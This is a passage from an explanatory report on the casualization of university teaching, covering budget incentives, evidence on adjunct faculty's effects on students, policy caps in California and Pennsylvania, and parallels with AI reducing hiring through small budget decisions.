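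How much spending AI would remove is also uncertain. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht criticizes a different forecast of an AI slump, arguing that money no longer paid in wages still goes to somebody. Owners spend some of it and save the rest, and those savings pay for investment, such as data centers. Falk and Tsoukalas consider owners' spending and find that it narrows the gap without closing it. In the seven-firm case, their formula implies that if owners spent half their profits in the industry, automation would fall only from 65% to about 61%. But their model covers a single period, so it leaves out the investment that Albrecht emphasizes.

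Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, start from a similar externality but reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, a central bank that keeps the economy at full employment can turn an AI slump into a boom. The bank may have to accept higher inflation at first and may later be unable to cut interest rates far enough, so they also suggest subsidizing employment. All of this is theory, and Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that job losses have not reached the scale at which the effect would show up in company profits.

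Lost oversight differs from lost spending because lower interest rates can replace the spending, but not a professor who would have questioned the budget or an analyst who would have spotted a bad loan. The harm may also fall on different people. A bank that dismisses the people who check its loans will bear many of the resulting losses itself, so it has a reason to keep them. The trap applies to oversight only to the extent that the harm falls on others, such as customers, the public or employers who would later have hired the experts the bank trained. There is no reason to expect firms to cut oversight to the same degree as they cut jobs in the model.

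### Shouldn't one administration prevent this?

A university has one president, one provost and one governing board, so the administration could refuse to drop a post if doing so saves 60 and destroys 90. In the formula, a single decision-maker makes N equal to 1, and the gap disappears. The example of 20 departments therefore can't explain casualization inside a real university unless something stops the administration from acting like a single owner.

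Ehrenberg, an economist who became an administrator at Cornell, concluded from his experience that the way universities are organized virtually guarantees that they don't act like one person pursuing one set of goals (*Adam Smith Goes to College*, 1999). More than a decade later, Cornell still used several budget systems. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Fuchs Explains Proposal for Massive Overhaul of Budget* (2010) describes a task force's proposal to pool all undergraduate tuition, $423 million before financial aid, and let the central administration divide it among seven colleges.

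Administrators may lack the information they need. The saving of 60 appears in the salary budget, but no account records the loss of 90. The work of a good appointment committee doesn't appear in the accounts either, and its value may become clear only when a bad appointment is made. Many of the leaders Cross and Goldenberg met did not track their hiring, but even leaders who did could have had an accurate headcount without knowing what the missing professors would have contributed.

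In *Centralized (CAM) Versus Decentralized Budgeting (RCM) Approaches in Implementing Public University Strategy*, Fethke and Policano (2021) mainly ask whether central administrators know enough. They credit central budgeting with a "conceptual if not actual ability" to deal with benefits that everyone shares, but argue that in practice deans spend their time lobbying for money and administrators mostly adjust last year's budget.

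Their figures from the University of Iowa show how strong that habit can be. Fethke and Policano used each college's share of the general fund in 2008 to predict its allocation in 2013. The engineering college had 29% more students by then but received about 2% less than its old share implied. Nursing had 34% fewer students and received about 6% less than predicted. These figures cover only one university over five years, but they suggest that a central administration can control the money without reconsidering where it should go. An engineering dean with many more students and almost the same budget would also have an obvious reason to hire by the course.

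Budget rules can also recreate the situation of the 20 departments inside a single institution. Under responsibility-centered budgeting, a college keeps the 60 and shares the 90 with everyone else. A former president of Boston University, writing in Inside Higher Ed, argues that this fragments a university and at the extreme turns it into a "holding company". He is defending the more centralized system he used, though, and in a 2011 survey he cites, fewer than half of doctoral universities used responsibility-centered budgeting (48% of private ones and 21% of public ones).

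Delegating the budget can make sense because a dean usually knows more than a provost about which courses students want. Fethke and Policano think responsibility-centered budgeting makes colleges more efficient and quicker to respond to change. They recommend a hybrid that keeps some central control so that budget decisions account for shared costs and benefits. They also warn that moving from central to decentralized budgeting is much easier than moving back.

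Leaders' incentives may be the hardest problem to fix. The former Boston University president reports that the median president of a doctoral institution has been in office for five years. If all 20 departments drop a post, the president can report a saving of 1,200 in this year's accounts. The damage of 1,800 a year may take much longer to appear, because senior professors can keep doing the committee work until they retire, and by then someone else will probably be president.

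Some leaders may not see lost oversight as a loss. A tenured professor who challenges a weak degree program is useful to the university but can be a nuisance to the administrator who proposed it. If leaders decide how many critics they will have, central control could lead to deeper cuts in oversight than departments would make on their own. It is hard to know how often this happens, since few administrators would admit to it.

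Even a well-informed president with the right incentives would have reason to count only the university's own losses. Fethke and Policano cite an estimate that basic research is worth about twice as much to society as to the researcher who does it, and much of the extra value goes to people with no connection to the university. At the national level there is no single owner. In 1982, the ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to a similar case. Connecticut and Massachusetts had lost almost half their coastal marshes between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of separate decisions to convert small tracts. Odum thought the public might well have supported saving the marshes, but the question of how much to keep never came up.

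## What did universities save, and what did they lose?

Universities saved money on teaching, but public universities seem to have spent much of it on other things. Students who started a subject with a teacher on a short contract were slightly less likely to continue with it. Students of long-term lecturers did about as well as students of tenured professors, and did better at one university. There is very little direct evidence on whether universities also got worse at catching their own mistakes.

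### Where the money went

Part-time teachers earn much less than tenured and tenure-track professors (64% less per hour, by one estimate), so colleges that employ more of them should have lower costs. In *Cost Savings or Cost Shifting?*, Hurlburt and McGarrah (2017) of the American Institutes for Research tested this using data that colleges report to the federal government.

In 2013, public four-year institutions with more than 22% part-time faculty spent 24% less on pay and benefits per full-time-equivalent teacher (two half-time teachers count as one) than those with less than 11%. Across all employees, the difference was 14%. At private four-year colleges, the differences were 37% for teachers and 19% for all employees.

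Faculty are only some of a college's employees, so a cut in their pay is usually a smaller percentage of the whole payroll. The smaller gap across the whole payroll therefore doesn't prove that colleges diverted the savings. Hiring part-timers also doesn't explain the whole 24%, because nearly half of the public institutions that used few of them were research universities, which tend to spend more anyway.

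Changes over time give a better idea of where the money went. Hurlburt and McGarrah compared institutions by how much their part-time share grew between 2003 and 2013. The last column below adds student services to the two categories before it.

| Type of institution | Growth in part-time share | Teaching, per student | Administration and maintenance, per student | All academic spending, per student |
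|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public four-year | Little or none | +8% | −6% | +4% |
| Public four-year | High | +4% | +6% | +6% |
| Private four-year | Little or none | +9% | +12% | +13% |
| Private four-year | High | +0.6% | −0.3% | +4% |
| Community college | Little or none | +7% | +5% | +6% |
| Community college | High | −1% | +3% | +1% |

Public universities that shifted heavily to part-time faculty held down spending on teaching but spent more on administration and maintenance, so their total spending grew about as much as it did at other public universities. Private colleges and community colleges that made the same shift held down both teaching and total spending. Hurlburt and McGarrah could not tell whether those colleges had planned to become more efficient or had run short of money.

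It is also unclear which change came first at the public universities. A dean may hire lecturers and have money left for a new office, or the cost of benefits and buildings may rise first and leave only enough for lecturers. The administration and maintenance category also covers academic support and running the campus, so the 6% increase did not all go to administrators.

Universities mostly did not pass the savings on to students as lower tuition. An earlier staffing brief from the Delta Cost Project found that average salary spending per full-time faculty member stayed almost flat from 2002 to 2010 while tuition rose. It attributed the tuition increases to benefits, new nonfaculty jobs and falling subsidies, among other things. At most types of four-year college, the number of faculty and other staff per administrator fell by about 40% between 1990 and 2012, to 2.5 or fewer. But tuition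 might have risen faster without part-time teachers.

### Graduation rates

Ehrenberg and Zhang (2004), in *Do Tenured and Tenure-Track Faculty Matter?*, tracked graduation rates at 734 four-year institutions as their faculty changed. They compared each institution with itself in other years, so lasting differences in wealth or reputation could not explain the result. They also adjusted for changes in students' test scores and in the share with Pell grants, which go to students from poorer families.

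At public institutions, a 10-percentage-point increase in the part-time share of faculty was associated with a 2.65-point drop in the share of students graduating within five or six years. The same increase in the share of full-time faculty off the tenure track was associated with a 2.22-point drop. At public universities whose highest degree is usually a master's, the drops were about 3 and 4.4 points, respectively. At private institutions, they were less than 1 point.

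These losses look large beside the savings. In 2003–04, full-time lecturers at public master's universities earned $43,129 on average, $6,596 less than assistant professors. Suppose such a university has 200 full-time faculty, admits 1,000 students a year and replaces 20 assistant professors with lecturers. It saves about $132,000 a year. If the staffing change caused the whole 4.4-point drop, 44 fewer students from each entering class would graduate within six years, or one for every $3,000 saved. Some of those students would graduate later. The saving would also be larger than this estimate, because lecturers often teach more classes and assistant professors go on to earn more.

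But the staffing change may not have caused the whole drop. A university in trouble might hire more lecturers and lose students for the same reason. Ehrenberg and Zhang tried to rule this out by adjusting for educational spending per student, which hardly changed their estimates. But a college can decline in ways that its spending doesn't show. They found only small effects on whether students finished their first year. At two-year colleges, where they could examine only part-time teaching, they found no evidence of harm.

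They also checked whether gains in research might make up for the loss, since professors should have more time for research if lecturers take over more of the teaching. At doctoral universities, a higher share of full-time lecturers did not bring in more outside research money per professor.

### From the first course to the next

A college's overall graduation rate cannot show which teachers affected it, so later studies followed individual students from their first course in a subject to the next. The main difficulty is that students choose their courses, so those taught by adjuncts may already differ from the rest. They may be older, for example, or studying part-time.

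Bettinger and Long (2010), in *Does Cheaper Mean Better?*, studied about 43,000 students who entered public four-year colleges in Ohio in 1998 and 1999. Students' interests can affect which instructors they choose, so the study used changes in which professors were available. When a professor goes on sabbatical, for example, that term's students are more likely to get a part-timer, whatever their interests. They estimated that students who had a part-timer for their first course in an academic subject later took about 7 more credits in it, and nearly 11 more if the subject was closely tied to a profession, such as education.

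These numbers are too large to take literally, since the average student took fewer than 5 further credits in a subject. They are also imprecise. Once Bettinger and Long allowed for students in a class section sharing a teacher, the result for professional subjects could easily have been due to chance. Simpler comparisons between students in the same course put the effect slightly below zero. The study is therefore better evidence against a big loss of interest than for a big gain.

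Figlio, Schapiro and Soter (2013), in *Are Tenure Track Professors Better Teachers?*, judged learning more directly, by students' grades in the next course. They studied 15,662 students who entered Northwestern, a highly selective private university, between 2001 and 2008. If a student began economics with a lecturer and political science with a professor, for example, they compared how well the student did in later classes in each subject, relative to classmates.

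Students were about 7 percentage points more likely to take another course in a subject if their first teacher was off the tenure track. Their grades in the next course were 0.06 points higher on a four-point scale, which is less than a fifth of the step from a B to a B+. Weaker students in the subjects with the toughest grading gained the most, nearly 0.18 points.

Schapiro was Northwestern's president, so he had an interest in showing that its staffing worked. A bigger limitation is that almost all of these teachers had a long-term relationship with the university, unlike adjuncts hired three weeks before classes start.

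Ran and Xu (2017), in *How and Why Do Adjunct Instructors Affect Students' Academic Outcomes*, distinguished teachers with contracts of a year or less from those with longer ones. Their records covered about 156,000 students who entered public colleges in one unnamed state between 2005 and 2010. They published a journal version, *Does Contractual Form Matter?*, in 2019. The table gives their 2017 results for four-year colleges. The comparison group is students whose first teacher was a long-term lecturer.

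| First teacher in the subject | Grade in that course | Chance of taking another course in the subject | Grade in the next course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term contract | 0.16 higher | 1.7 points lower | 0.02 lower |
| Tenure-track | 0.10 lower | 1.0 point higher | No clear difference |
| Tenured | 0.17 lower | 1.5 points higher | No clear difference |

Students got their best grades from short-term teachers but were least likely to continue after being taught by them. Long-term lecturers prepared the students who did continue about as well as professors did.

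The effect on staying in college may be larger. Using their preferred method, Ran and Xu estimated that students at four-year colleges who took all their first-year courses with short-term teachers were 8 percentage points less likely to return for a second year than those who took them all with long-term lecturers. At two-year colleges the gap was 11 points. But when they compared students who had taken the same set of courses, the gap shrank to about 4 points at four-year colleges and disappeared at two-year colleges.

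The type of contract probably explains much of the disagreement between these studies. Bettinger and Long counted only part-timers as adjuncts, while Figlio and his colleagues mostly studied established lecturers. The subject also matters. In professional fields, Bettinger and Long found some signs that adjuncts over 40, who were more likely to have worked in the profession, encouraged more students to major in the field. But a part-timer can interest a student in accounting without helping her stay in college. Bettinger and Long's earlier research found that students with many adjuncts in their first semester were less likely to return for a second year.

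When students do worse with adjuncts, the cause may be the job more than the teacher. *Limited Contracts, Limited Quality?*, a study of public colleges in Arkansas, compared the same teachers in different jobs and found that their students did better when the teachers were full-time. If that is right, a university could give its current adjuncts better jobs and recover some of what it lost.

### Committees, advising and criticism

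These studies focus on students and leave out most of what professors do for the institution. Ehrenberg and Zhang wrote that a fuller account of costs would have to include governance, advising and curriculum development. Bettinger and Long added committee work and the time administrators spend monitoring part-timers and replacing those who leave.

Johnson and Fuesting (2026) provide some of the few recent numbers, from a CUPA-HR survey of institutions' policies in 2024–25. They found that 67% of institutions expected adjuncts only to teach. Another 22% expected or encouraged them to do other work without paying them for it, and 10% paid them for it.

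A survey of policies can't show how many adjuncts serve on committees anyway, but the policies suit the way most adjuncts work. About 79% teach six credit hours or fewer a term at the institution, usually one or two courses, and many have careers elsewhere. An accountant who teaches on Tuesday evenings is unlikely to spend a weekend reading a proposal for a new degree, especially without pay.

The shared work therefore probably falls on fewer people. Colby's headcounts work out to 1.7 contingent teachers for every tenured or tenure-track professor in 2002 and 2.1 in 2023. If each of those teachers needs somebody to hire them, review them and plan their courses, each professor has more to do than before. This is an inference from headcounts, without data on workloads. Full-time lecturers may do some of the extra work, and committees may have become less thorough.

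Colleges could have hired professional advisers to give students the help that professors once gave. Spending on student services grew quickly, but Hurlburt and McGarrah found that at public four-year institutions it rose by 18% to 21% per student whether or not the part-time share of the faculty had grown. If colleges had been paying to replace lost advising, we would expect spending to have risen faster where part-timers had taken over more of the teaching. Student services spending also includes admissions and financial aid, so a small shift toward advising might not show up.

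The AAUP argues that teachers without job security are afraid to criticize the administration. This is plausible but even harder to test, because an adjunct may stay silent for other reasons, such as having no contact with administrators.

Grading may offer a rough test of how job insecurity affects teachers' judgment, because failing a student can hurt the teacher. Wake Forest University's *New study looks at gender, teaching contracts and grade inflation* describes research by Amanda Griffith and Veronica Sovero at a large public research university. Women with temporary or tenure-track jobs gave higher grades than tenured women, and women who gave higher grades seemed more likely to keep their jobs. Ran and Xu similarly found that teachers with less job security gave higher grades.

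If teachers grade more leniently to keep their jobs, some may also criticize less in meetings, though grades are not evidence of this. Tenure-track women also gave higher grades, which complicates the case for tenure. The probation before tenure may discourage unwelcome judgments too.

Researchers could study governance much as Ehrenberg and Zhang studied graduation, by following institutions as their faculty changed and counting how often committees and senates rejected or amended administrators' proposals. A decline would suggest weaker faculty oversight, although it could also mean that the proposals had improved. So far, there is reasonable evidence that most colleges do not expect adjuncts to help run the institution, but little evidence of how much this has worsened decisions.

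### What a department could see

The psychology chair who hires two part-timers in August sees the saving in the budget right away. By December the chair also sees the grades, which probably look good. At the four-year colleges Ran and Xu studied, students of short-term teachers were about 2 percentage points more likely to pass than students of long-term lecturers. The department's first evidence therefore suggests that the cheaper teachers are also better.

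The harm to students is too small to notice in a single class. In a section of 30, a drop of 1.7 percentage points in the chance of taking another course means a loss of about half an enrollment. A department that hires short-term teachers for 40 sections would lose about 20 later enrollments. Where budgets follow enrollment, this reduces the department's income, and Bettinger and Long point out that such a department has a reason to use fewer adjuncts if they discourage students. But the chair would struggle to distinguish the loss of those 20 enrollments from ordinary changes in demand.

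Students who leave college are even harder to trace. If one course makes up a tenth of a student's first year, Ran and Xu's 8-point estimate comes to 0.8 points per course, or about one student for every four sections. A student who drops out stops taking courses in every department, so other departments lose most of the tuition.

A central administration could find these losses in ordinary student records, as researchers did, but it has no comparable records that show the effects of weaker committees. If a committee approves a degree program that a retired professor would have opposed, and the program fails six years later, the accounts will not show any link between that loss and the post her department gave up when she retired.

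## Which checks on casualization failed, and which held?

Because a department sees its own saving but little of the wider loss, any limit on casualization had to come from outside the department. Most limits did not work. The AAUP recommended ceilings that no university had to follow, and accreditors asked for enough full-time faculty without saying how many. California's community colleges still have not reached a target the state set in 1988. The strongest limit is probably the cap on temporary faculty in the union contract at Pennsylvania's state universities, though this judgment is based more on the cap's design than on measured results.

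### Ceilings and standards without force

Since 1980, the AAUP has recommended that faculty off the tenure track provide no more than 15% of an institution's teaching and no more than 25% of any department's. The AAUP's *Contingent Appointments and the Academic Profession* (2003, revised 2023) reaffirms both figures. It accepts contingent appointments in specialized fields and emergencies, such as covering for a professor on sabbatical.

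The AAUP cannot fine a university or block an appointment, and the American Historical Association presents the ceilings as "guidelines". The part-time share of the faculty had risen each time the AAUP repeated the ceilings. A federal study put it at 32% in 1980, and the AAUP's *The Status of Non-Tenure-Track Faculty* (1993) put it at 38%. *AAUP Issues Statement on Use Of Contingent Faculty Appointments*, in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, put it at 43% by the time of the 2003 statement. In fall 2022, part-time faculty made up 49% of the faculty, and part-time and full-time contingent faculty together made up 68%.

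The ceilings apply to teaching, not headcount, so the gap between practice and the recommendation is smaller than it looks from the 68% figure, but it is still large. At California's community colleges, part-timers alone taught 45% of course sections in 2022–23.

Accreditors have more power, because a college needs their approval before its students can get federal aid. Their standards generally call for an adequate or sufficient number of full-time faculty, and each college argues that it has enough. In *Instructional Staff Employment in Higher Education* (2019), the economist Steven Shulman analyzed federal data for accredited institutions in 2013, which give an idea of what accreditors accepted. About 79% of faculty at public two-year colleges were off the tenure track. The online campus of the for-profit University of Phoenix had 311 full-time faculty and 14,890 part-timers.

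If a college whose faculty is 2% full-time can meet the standard, the standard can't rule out much. A vague standard does have some advantages, since the right number for a nursing school may be wrong for a music conservatory. Accreditors may also have stopped some colleges from casualizing further, which wouldn't show up in these figures.

Faculty senates were much closer to the decisions but had little say over money, and Kezar and Gehrke's survey found they had little say over hiring priorities either. Professors usually have more influence over whom to hire than over how many permanent posts to fund. Even under the Pennsylvania contract, a department recommends a candidate only after the university has approved the vacancy, and the president makes the final decision.

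Casualization can also weaken a senate as it proceeds. The AAUP's 1993 report says that faculty off the tenure track were usually outside the governance structure, so each time a lecturer replaced a professor, the senate could lose a vote against the next replacement. But it is unclear how many professors would have voted against replacement. In its 2023 revision, the AAUP acknowledges that both faculty and administrators took part in the decisions that led to heavy reliance on contingent teachers.

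### Who counts as faculty?

Accurate national data might have helped trustees and legislators see casualization happening, though data alone could not have limited it. But Cross and Goldenberg found that universities often could not supply accurate numbers. Even accurate numbers depended heavily on job titles.

Shulman separates faculty from instructors employed without faculty status. The last column below adds these instructors to the contingent total, using his counts and leaving out graduate assistants.

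| University, 2013 | Part-time contingent faculty | Instructors without faculty status | Contingent share of faculty | Contingent share with these instructors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Florida | 4 | 647 | 34.6% | 58.0% |
| South Florida (main campus) | 435 | 0 | 51.4% | 51.4% |
| MIT | 1 | 566 | 0.9% | 36.4% |
| Stanford | 2 | 547 | 3.4% | 35.9% |

By the usual measure, which leaves out instructors, the University of Central Florida relied much less on contingent faculty than the University of South Florida did. When instructors are included, Central Florida relied on contingent faculty more than South Florida did. The two universities may have employed similar people but reported them differently.

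There is no sign that these universities chose titles to hide anything, and they had no binding ceiling to avoid. But MIT would have complied almost perfectly with a ceiling that applied only to people with faculty status. If exceeding that ceiling had carried a penalty, other universities would have had a reason to copy MIT's titles.

Another gap in the federal data is that NCES has not collected faculty demographic data by discipline since 2004, according to the AAUP. This makes it hard to tell how common contingent appointments are in any one field, so nobody could use the national figures to check whether departments stayed within the AAUP's 25% ceiling.

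### California's 75% goal

California's community colleges teach about two million students in 73 districts. In 1988, the state passed a law recognizing a goal that full-time faculty teach at least 75% of credit instruction hours. Full-time faculty normally have tenure or are working toward it, so the goal amounted to a 25% ceiling on contingent teaching. But the law was weakly worded, declaring only that the Legislature "wishes to recognize and make efforts to address" a policy that the system's board already had.

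According to the California State Auditor's *California Community Colleges* (2023), only 18 districts had reached a full-time share of 75% at any time since 1999, and none had stayed there for more than five years. Across the system, the share fell from 65% in 2003 to 55% in 2015, then recovered to nearly 60% by 2021.

The state also required each district to employ a minimum number of full-time faculty, known as its faculty obligation number. According to *Full-Time Faculty Obligation*, from the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office, a district below its number loses revenue equal to the average cost of a replacement for each missing teacher. The auditors found that districts continually employed more full-time faculty than the rule required.

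But a district could comply forever without getting any closer to 75%. Under the regulation, which the Riverside district (RCCD) reproduces, a district below 75% only has to increase its obligation in line with its funded enrollment. Suppose a district has 200 full-time teachers and part-timers who do the work of another 200, so its full-time share is 50%. If enrollment grows by 10%, it must have 220 full-time teachers, but it can also hire part-timers to do the work of 20 more, which leaves the share at 50%.

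The obligation usually falls when enrollment falls. In years when the board judges state funding inadequate, a district can maintain its full-time percentage instead of its full-time numbers. The statewide obligation fell slightly over twenty years. The penalty may have prevented deeper cuts, but it is hard to tell, because most districts would apparently have met such a low requirement anyway.

The Chancellor's Office, which oversees the districts, also had a poor measure of progress. It counted the full-time faculty districts employed rather than the hours they taught. The count included librarians, counselors and professors on leave. If a part-timer covered 15 credit hours for a professor on sabbatical, the formula counted 15 full-time hours and no part-time ones. In the Kern district, the official full-time share was 65%, but full-time faculty taught 56% of credit hours. The two measures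 were almost the same in two of the other three districts the auditors examined, partly because the formula also left out extra classes taught by full-time professors.

The law set a goal for teaching, and nobody was measuring that accurately. Still, the Chancellor's Office reasonably objected to counting only classroom hours. Full-time faculty also develop courses and serve on committees, and a district could raise its score by moving them from that work into more classes. If the purpose is to keep enough people to help run a college, a headcount could be the better measure.

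### What the hiring money bought

California then tried paying for full-time posts. The legislature added $50 million a year from 2018–19 and another $100 million a year from 2021–22, for a total of $450 million by 2022–23. The auditors checked how four districts had used their shares:

- Foothill-De Anza spent at least $378,000 of its first $1.1 million on part-time faculty, and later all $2.6 million of a new allocation. It explained that hiring a full-time professor could take up to a year. It used the money properly in later years.
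- San Diego created 13 posts but never spent more than 65% of its first annual allocation on them. About $4 million built up, which the district did not notice until the audit.
- Kern and Los Rios put the money into their general funds and could not prove that it had created any new posts.

The full-time share rose over these years, and the auditors thought the money might have helped. But enrollment also fell by nearly 17% after fall 2019. Colleges can drop part-timers quickly when they have fewer students, which raises the full-time share even if they hire no new professors.

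After the audit, California required more reporting. Districts must report every March on their full-time teaching and their use of the hiring money under California Education Code section 87891, and the Chancellor's Office must verify the spending under section 87893. The Chancellor's Office's *2022-23 California Community Colleges Academic Hiring Report* (2024) found that full-time faculty taught 52% of course sections on their own, or 54% when weighted by the number of students. Districts had spent 95% of the $450 million, but Santa Barbara had spent none of its $5.1 million and San Diego only 55% of its $15.7 million.

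Reaching 75% would cost much more than the legislature has provided. The auditors cite 2021 estimates of $131,000 a year for a full-time teacher and $45,000 for part-time teaching of the same 15 credits, a difference of $86,000. The hiring report puts full-time faculty at 16,305 full-time equivalents, or 60% of the total. (It prints the total as 19,051, which would make the share 86%, but this is presumably an error because the other measures are much closer to 60%.) If 60% is right, the colleges needed about 4,100 more full-time teachers, at an extra cost of roughly $350 million a year, compared with the $150 million the state was providing.

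Progress is slow even with that money. The report's figures imply that districts hired about 1,030 full-time faculty in 2022–23 and lost 860, a net gain of about 170. At that rate, closing the gap would take more than twenty years.

In November 2024 the board voted to apply the faculty obligation in full for fall 2025, according to Citizen Portal's *Board approves full implementation of FON for fall 2025* (2024), an AI-written summary of the meeting. The summary puts the full-time share at 58.3%, still below its 2003 level. Faculty groups at the meeting welcomed the decision but warned that the obligation alone would not get the colleges to 75%. In April 2025, the California State Auditor reported that districts' spending on administrators had grown faster than spending on faculty. Districts most often said they needed managers to run growing grant programs.

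### Pennsylvania's cap on temporary faculty

Pennsylvania's State System of Higher Education (PASSHE) has a stricter rule in its contract with the faculty union, APSCUF. Temporary and regular part-time faculty can make up no more than 25% of the faculty at each university, measured in full-time equivalents against the total from the previous October. Full-time temporary teachers count toward the cap, so a university can't get around it by moving adjuncts into full-time lecturer jobs on temporary contracts.

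The union has the information to enforce the 25% limit. Twice a year, each university must give the union the names of all temporary faculty in every department, and the union also receives copies of appointment letters. If a university exceeds the limit, the union can file a grievance that starts at the third step of the usual procedure. The university must then write a plan to get back under the limit, and the head of the system must discuss the plan with the union before approving it.

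The 25% limit has two main exceptions. Temporary teachers who replace regular faculty on approved leave do not count toward it, and a university can exceed it if the local union agrees in writing. The current contract runs from July 2023 to June 2027, according to PASSHE's *Summary of the Major Provisions of the Tentative Faculty Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2024).

Pennsylvania's 25% cap is well below common practice. In Shulman's 2013 data, public master's universities had 70,357 tenured and tenure-track faculty, 19,623 full-time contingent faculty and 55,977 part-timers. If a full teaching load is four courses a semester, as it is at West Chester University in the Pennsylvania system, and a typical part-timer teaches one or two, contingent faculty made up between 32% and 40% of the full-time-equivalent faculty at these universities.

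In a submission to AASHE (2022), an association that rates colleges on sustainability, West Chester described the cap as a contractual limit on part-time faculty at all 14 universities then in the system. The administration evidently knew about the rule and regarded it as binding. To judge how well the cap works, we would need each university's actual percentage of part-time faculty and the number of exceptions that local unions have granted. Even those figures might not isolate the cap's effect, because a union strong enough to win it might have protected tenured posts without it.

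A university can also comply without hiring any professors. It can lower its contingent share by dismissing temporary teachers and putting more students in each class.

### Rights to a permanent job

A cap protects permanent posts but doesn't entitle any particular adjunct to one. Some contracts and laws instead give individual teachers a route to a secure job after enough years of service. This could help many people, because teachers on short contracts often stay for years. The AAUP reported in 1993 that part-time faculty had spent an average of 6.5 years at the same institution, though 62% of them had appointments that ended with the current term.

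An employer might end the contract before the right applies, as a department chair in Lounder's study said her administration often did.

In Pennsylvania, a university must offer a tenure-track position to a temporary teacher who has worked full-time in the same department for five consecutive academic years if most of the department's regular faculty vote for it. But part-time teachers don't qualify, and a university could let a full-time teacher go after the fourth year.

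Another clause in the same contract partly deals with this problem by having departments track courses rather than individual instructors. Every fall, each department reviews the courses that temporary faculty have taught over eight semesters. If these add up to a full-time job, the department recommends that the president create a permanent post. The president can refuse but must explain why in writing, and temporary faculty then cannot teach those courses for two years unless the university and the local union agree.

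Suppose four lecturers in turn each taught the same statistics courses for a year. None of them would have a personal claim to a permanent job, but the department could show that it had needed a full-time statistician for four years. A president who refused to create the post could not hire a fifth lecturer either. The university could still get around the clause by canceling the courses or assigning them to its existing professors. How much the clause matters depends on how often departments make these recommendations and what presidents do with them.

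Britain has given employees a similar right by law since 2002. Someone on successive fixed-term contracts normally becomes permanent after four years, unless the employer can objectively justify another fixed term. Service before July 2002 did not count, so the first employees benefited in 2006. In 2015, more than a third of UK academics were still on fixed-term contracts, according to the University and College Union. The share might have been higher without the law, but universities could still hire new people on short contracts.

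Since August 2024, casual employees in Australia have had a new route to permanent work. After six months, or twelve in a small business, they can notify their employer that the job is no longer really casual. The employer can refuse on several grounds, including fair and reasonable operational ones. A right that begins after six months is harder to avoid than one that begins after four years, but universities could still use the gaps between semesters to avoid it. The law is too recent for there to be much evidence of how universities have responded.

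The most encouraging case is Western Michigan University, where the faculty union negotiated tenurable positions for a group of full-time specialists, including health specialists and aviation teachers. The AAUP reports that the tenured share of the faculty rose from 35% in 2002 to 48% in 2010 and was still 45% in 2022. The change cost very little, because these teachers already had ranks, some due-process rights and job security with four-year reviews. But cheap part-time teaching continued. In Shulman's 2013 data, Western Michigan had only 69 full-time contingent faculty but 556 part-timers, who were 39% of the faculty.

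### What made some checks more effective

These cases support only a short list of lessons, since few of the rules had any real force and nobody tested them experimentally. Three features seem to matter:

- The check limits the cheap option. The approvals that universities required for permanent posts made adjuncts more attractive, because hiring by the course needed almost none. Pennsylvania's cap applies to the temporary posts themselves.
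- Someone outside the department has both a reason to enforce the limit and the power to do it. The AAUP had the reason but not the power. California's Chancellor's Office gained nothing when districts hired adjuncts, but it still failed to track the hiring money. APSCUF represents the faculty whose posts are at stake, and it can file a grievance.
- The check counts the work, whatever the job title or contract. California's formula missed part-timers who covered for professors on leave, and a rule based on faculty status would miss most of MIT's contingent instructors. Pennsylvania's review of eight semesters of courses is the best example of a rule that is hard to avoid by relabeling a job or replacing the person in it.

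A union has reason to defend a permanent post even if the professor's committee work is worth less than the university would save by cutting the post, so a strongly enforced cap could also block sensible cuts.

Checking each hire in advance seems less important. Pennsylvania's cap applies to an annual total, so department chairs can still fill a class in August as long as the university stays within the year's limit. Any such cap requires counting the total, but counting alone isn't enough, as the steady rise in the federal figures shows.

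Some reforms need much more money than others. Western Michigan needed little because the teachers it converted were already full-time and fairly secure, while California would need hundreds of millions of dollars a year to replace part-timers. A legislature that demands more professors without paying for them is likely to get very few. Someone also has to track how the money is spent, or a district can leave $4 million unspent without noticing.

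## Is AI replacing people through the same kind of decisions?

AI is to some extent replacing people through the same kind of small budget decisions. Companies that adopt AI seem to hire fewer junior workers without dismissing more people, much as universities added lecturers without firing professors. But large companies usually buy AI centrally, while a department chair could often hire an adjunct without asking anyone. University faculty describe using AI to cover for missing staff, though nobody seems to have measured how often.

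### How a vacancy could disappear

Suppose eight people work in a university registrar's office and one of them leaves. Money is short, so the registrar leaves the post open for a few months. The university has already bought an AI chatbot from its software budget, and the other seven start using it to answer students' emails and check transcripts. The registrar then bases next year's budget on seven salaries. To get the eighth back, she has to explain why an office that managed with seven people now needs more.

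In this example, the registrar was saving money in a bad year, the technology office was buying software for the whole campus, and the staff were trying to get through their email. None of them chose to replace a person with AI, but the post disappears because next year's budget starts from this year's figures.

No published study seems to have followed a post through all of these steps. There is fairly good evidence that some employers hire fewer junior people after adopting AI, and some testimony that the remaining staff use AI to handle extra work. The evidence that staff numbers then stay permanently lower is very thin.

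Some employers have turned the first step into a rule. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees in a memo that teams had to show why AI could not do the work before asking for more staff. Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, announced a similar rule the same month.

Such a rule gives AI the kind of advantage that adjuncts had over professors, because a manager has to make a case for hiring a person but not for leaving the work to software. It is hard to know how many posts these rules have prevented, because some managers may never ask if they expect a refusal, and those who badly want to hire can presumably write a convincing justification.

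### Faculty who use AI in place of assistants

The closest thing to direct evidence from universities is a report the AAUP published in December 2026. It draws on an April survey in which more than 200 full-time and part-time faculty described their experience with AI. Whitford writes that several used AI in place of teaching assistants, graders and administrative staff they no longer had. A part-time social scientist used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, as a "teaching assistant" because the campus had no human ones, and thought the courses were better designed as a result. A tenure-track science or engineering professor used AI for grading, study guides, presentations and email, reasoning that the job's pay did not cover administrative work as well as teaching.

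In these accounts, AI did not take the assistants' jobs, because the assistants had already gone or the campus had none. AI made it easier to manage without them. That can still affect whether they come back, because a professor who grades two hundred essays with AI has a weaker case for asking the dean to pay for a grader.

One respondent described the last step almost exactly. The respondent said that administrators at their institution "hope to cut staff and have AI make up ...", and that librarians had been told to use AI to make up for understaffing, "with the understanding that understaffing will become permanent." This is one person's account of what other people were told, and Whitford does not name the institution.

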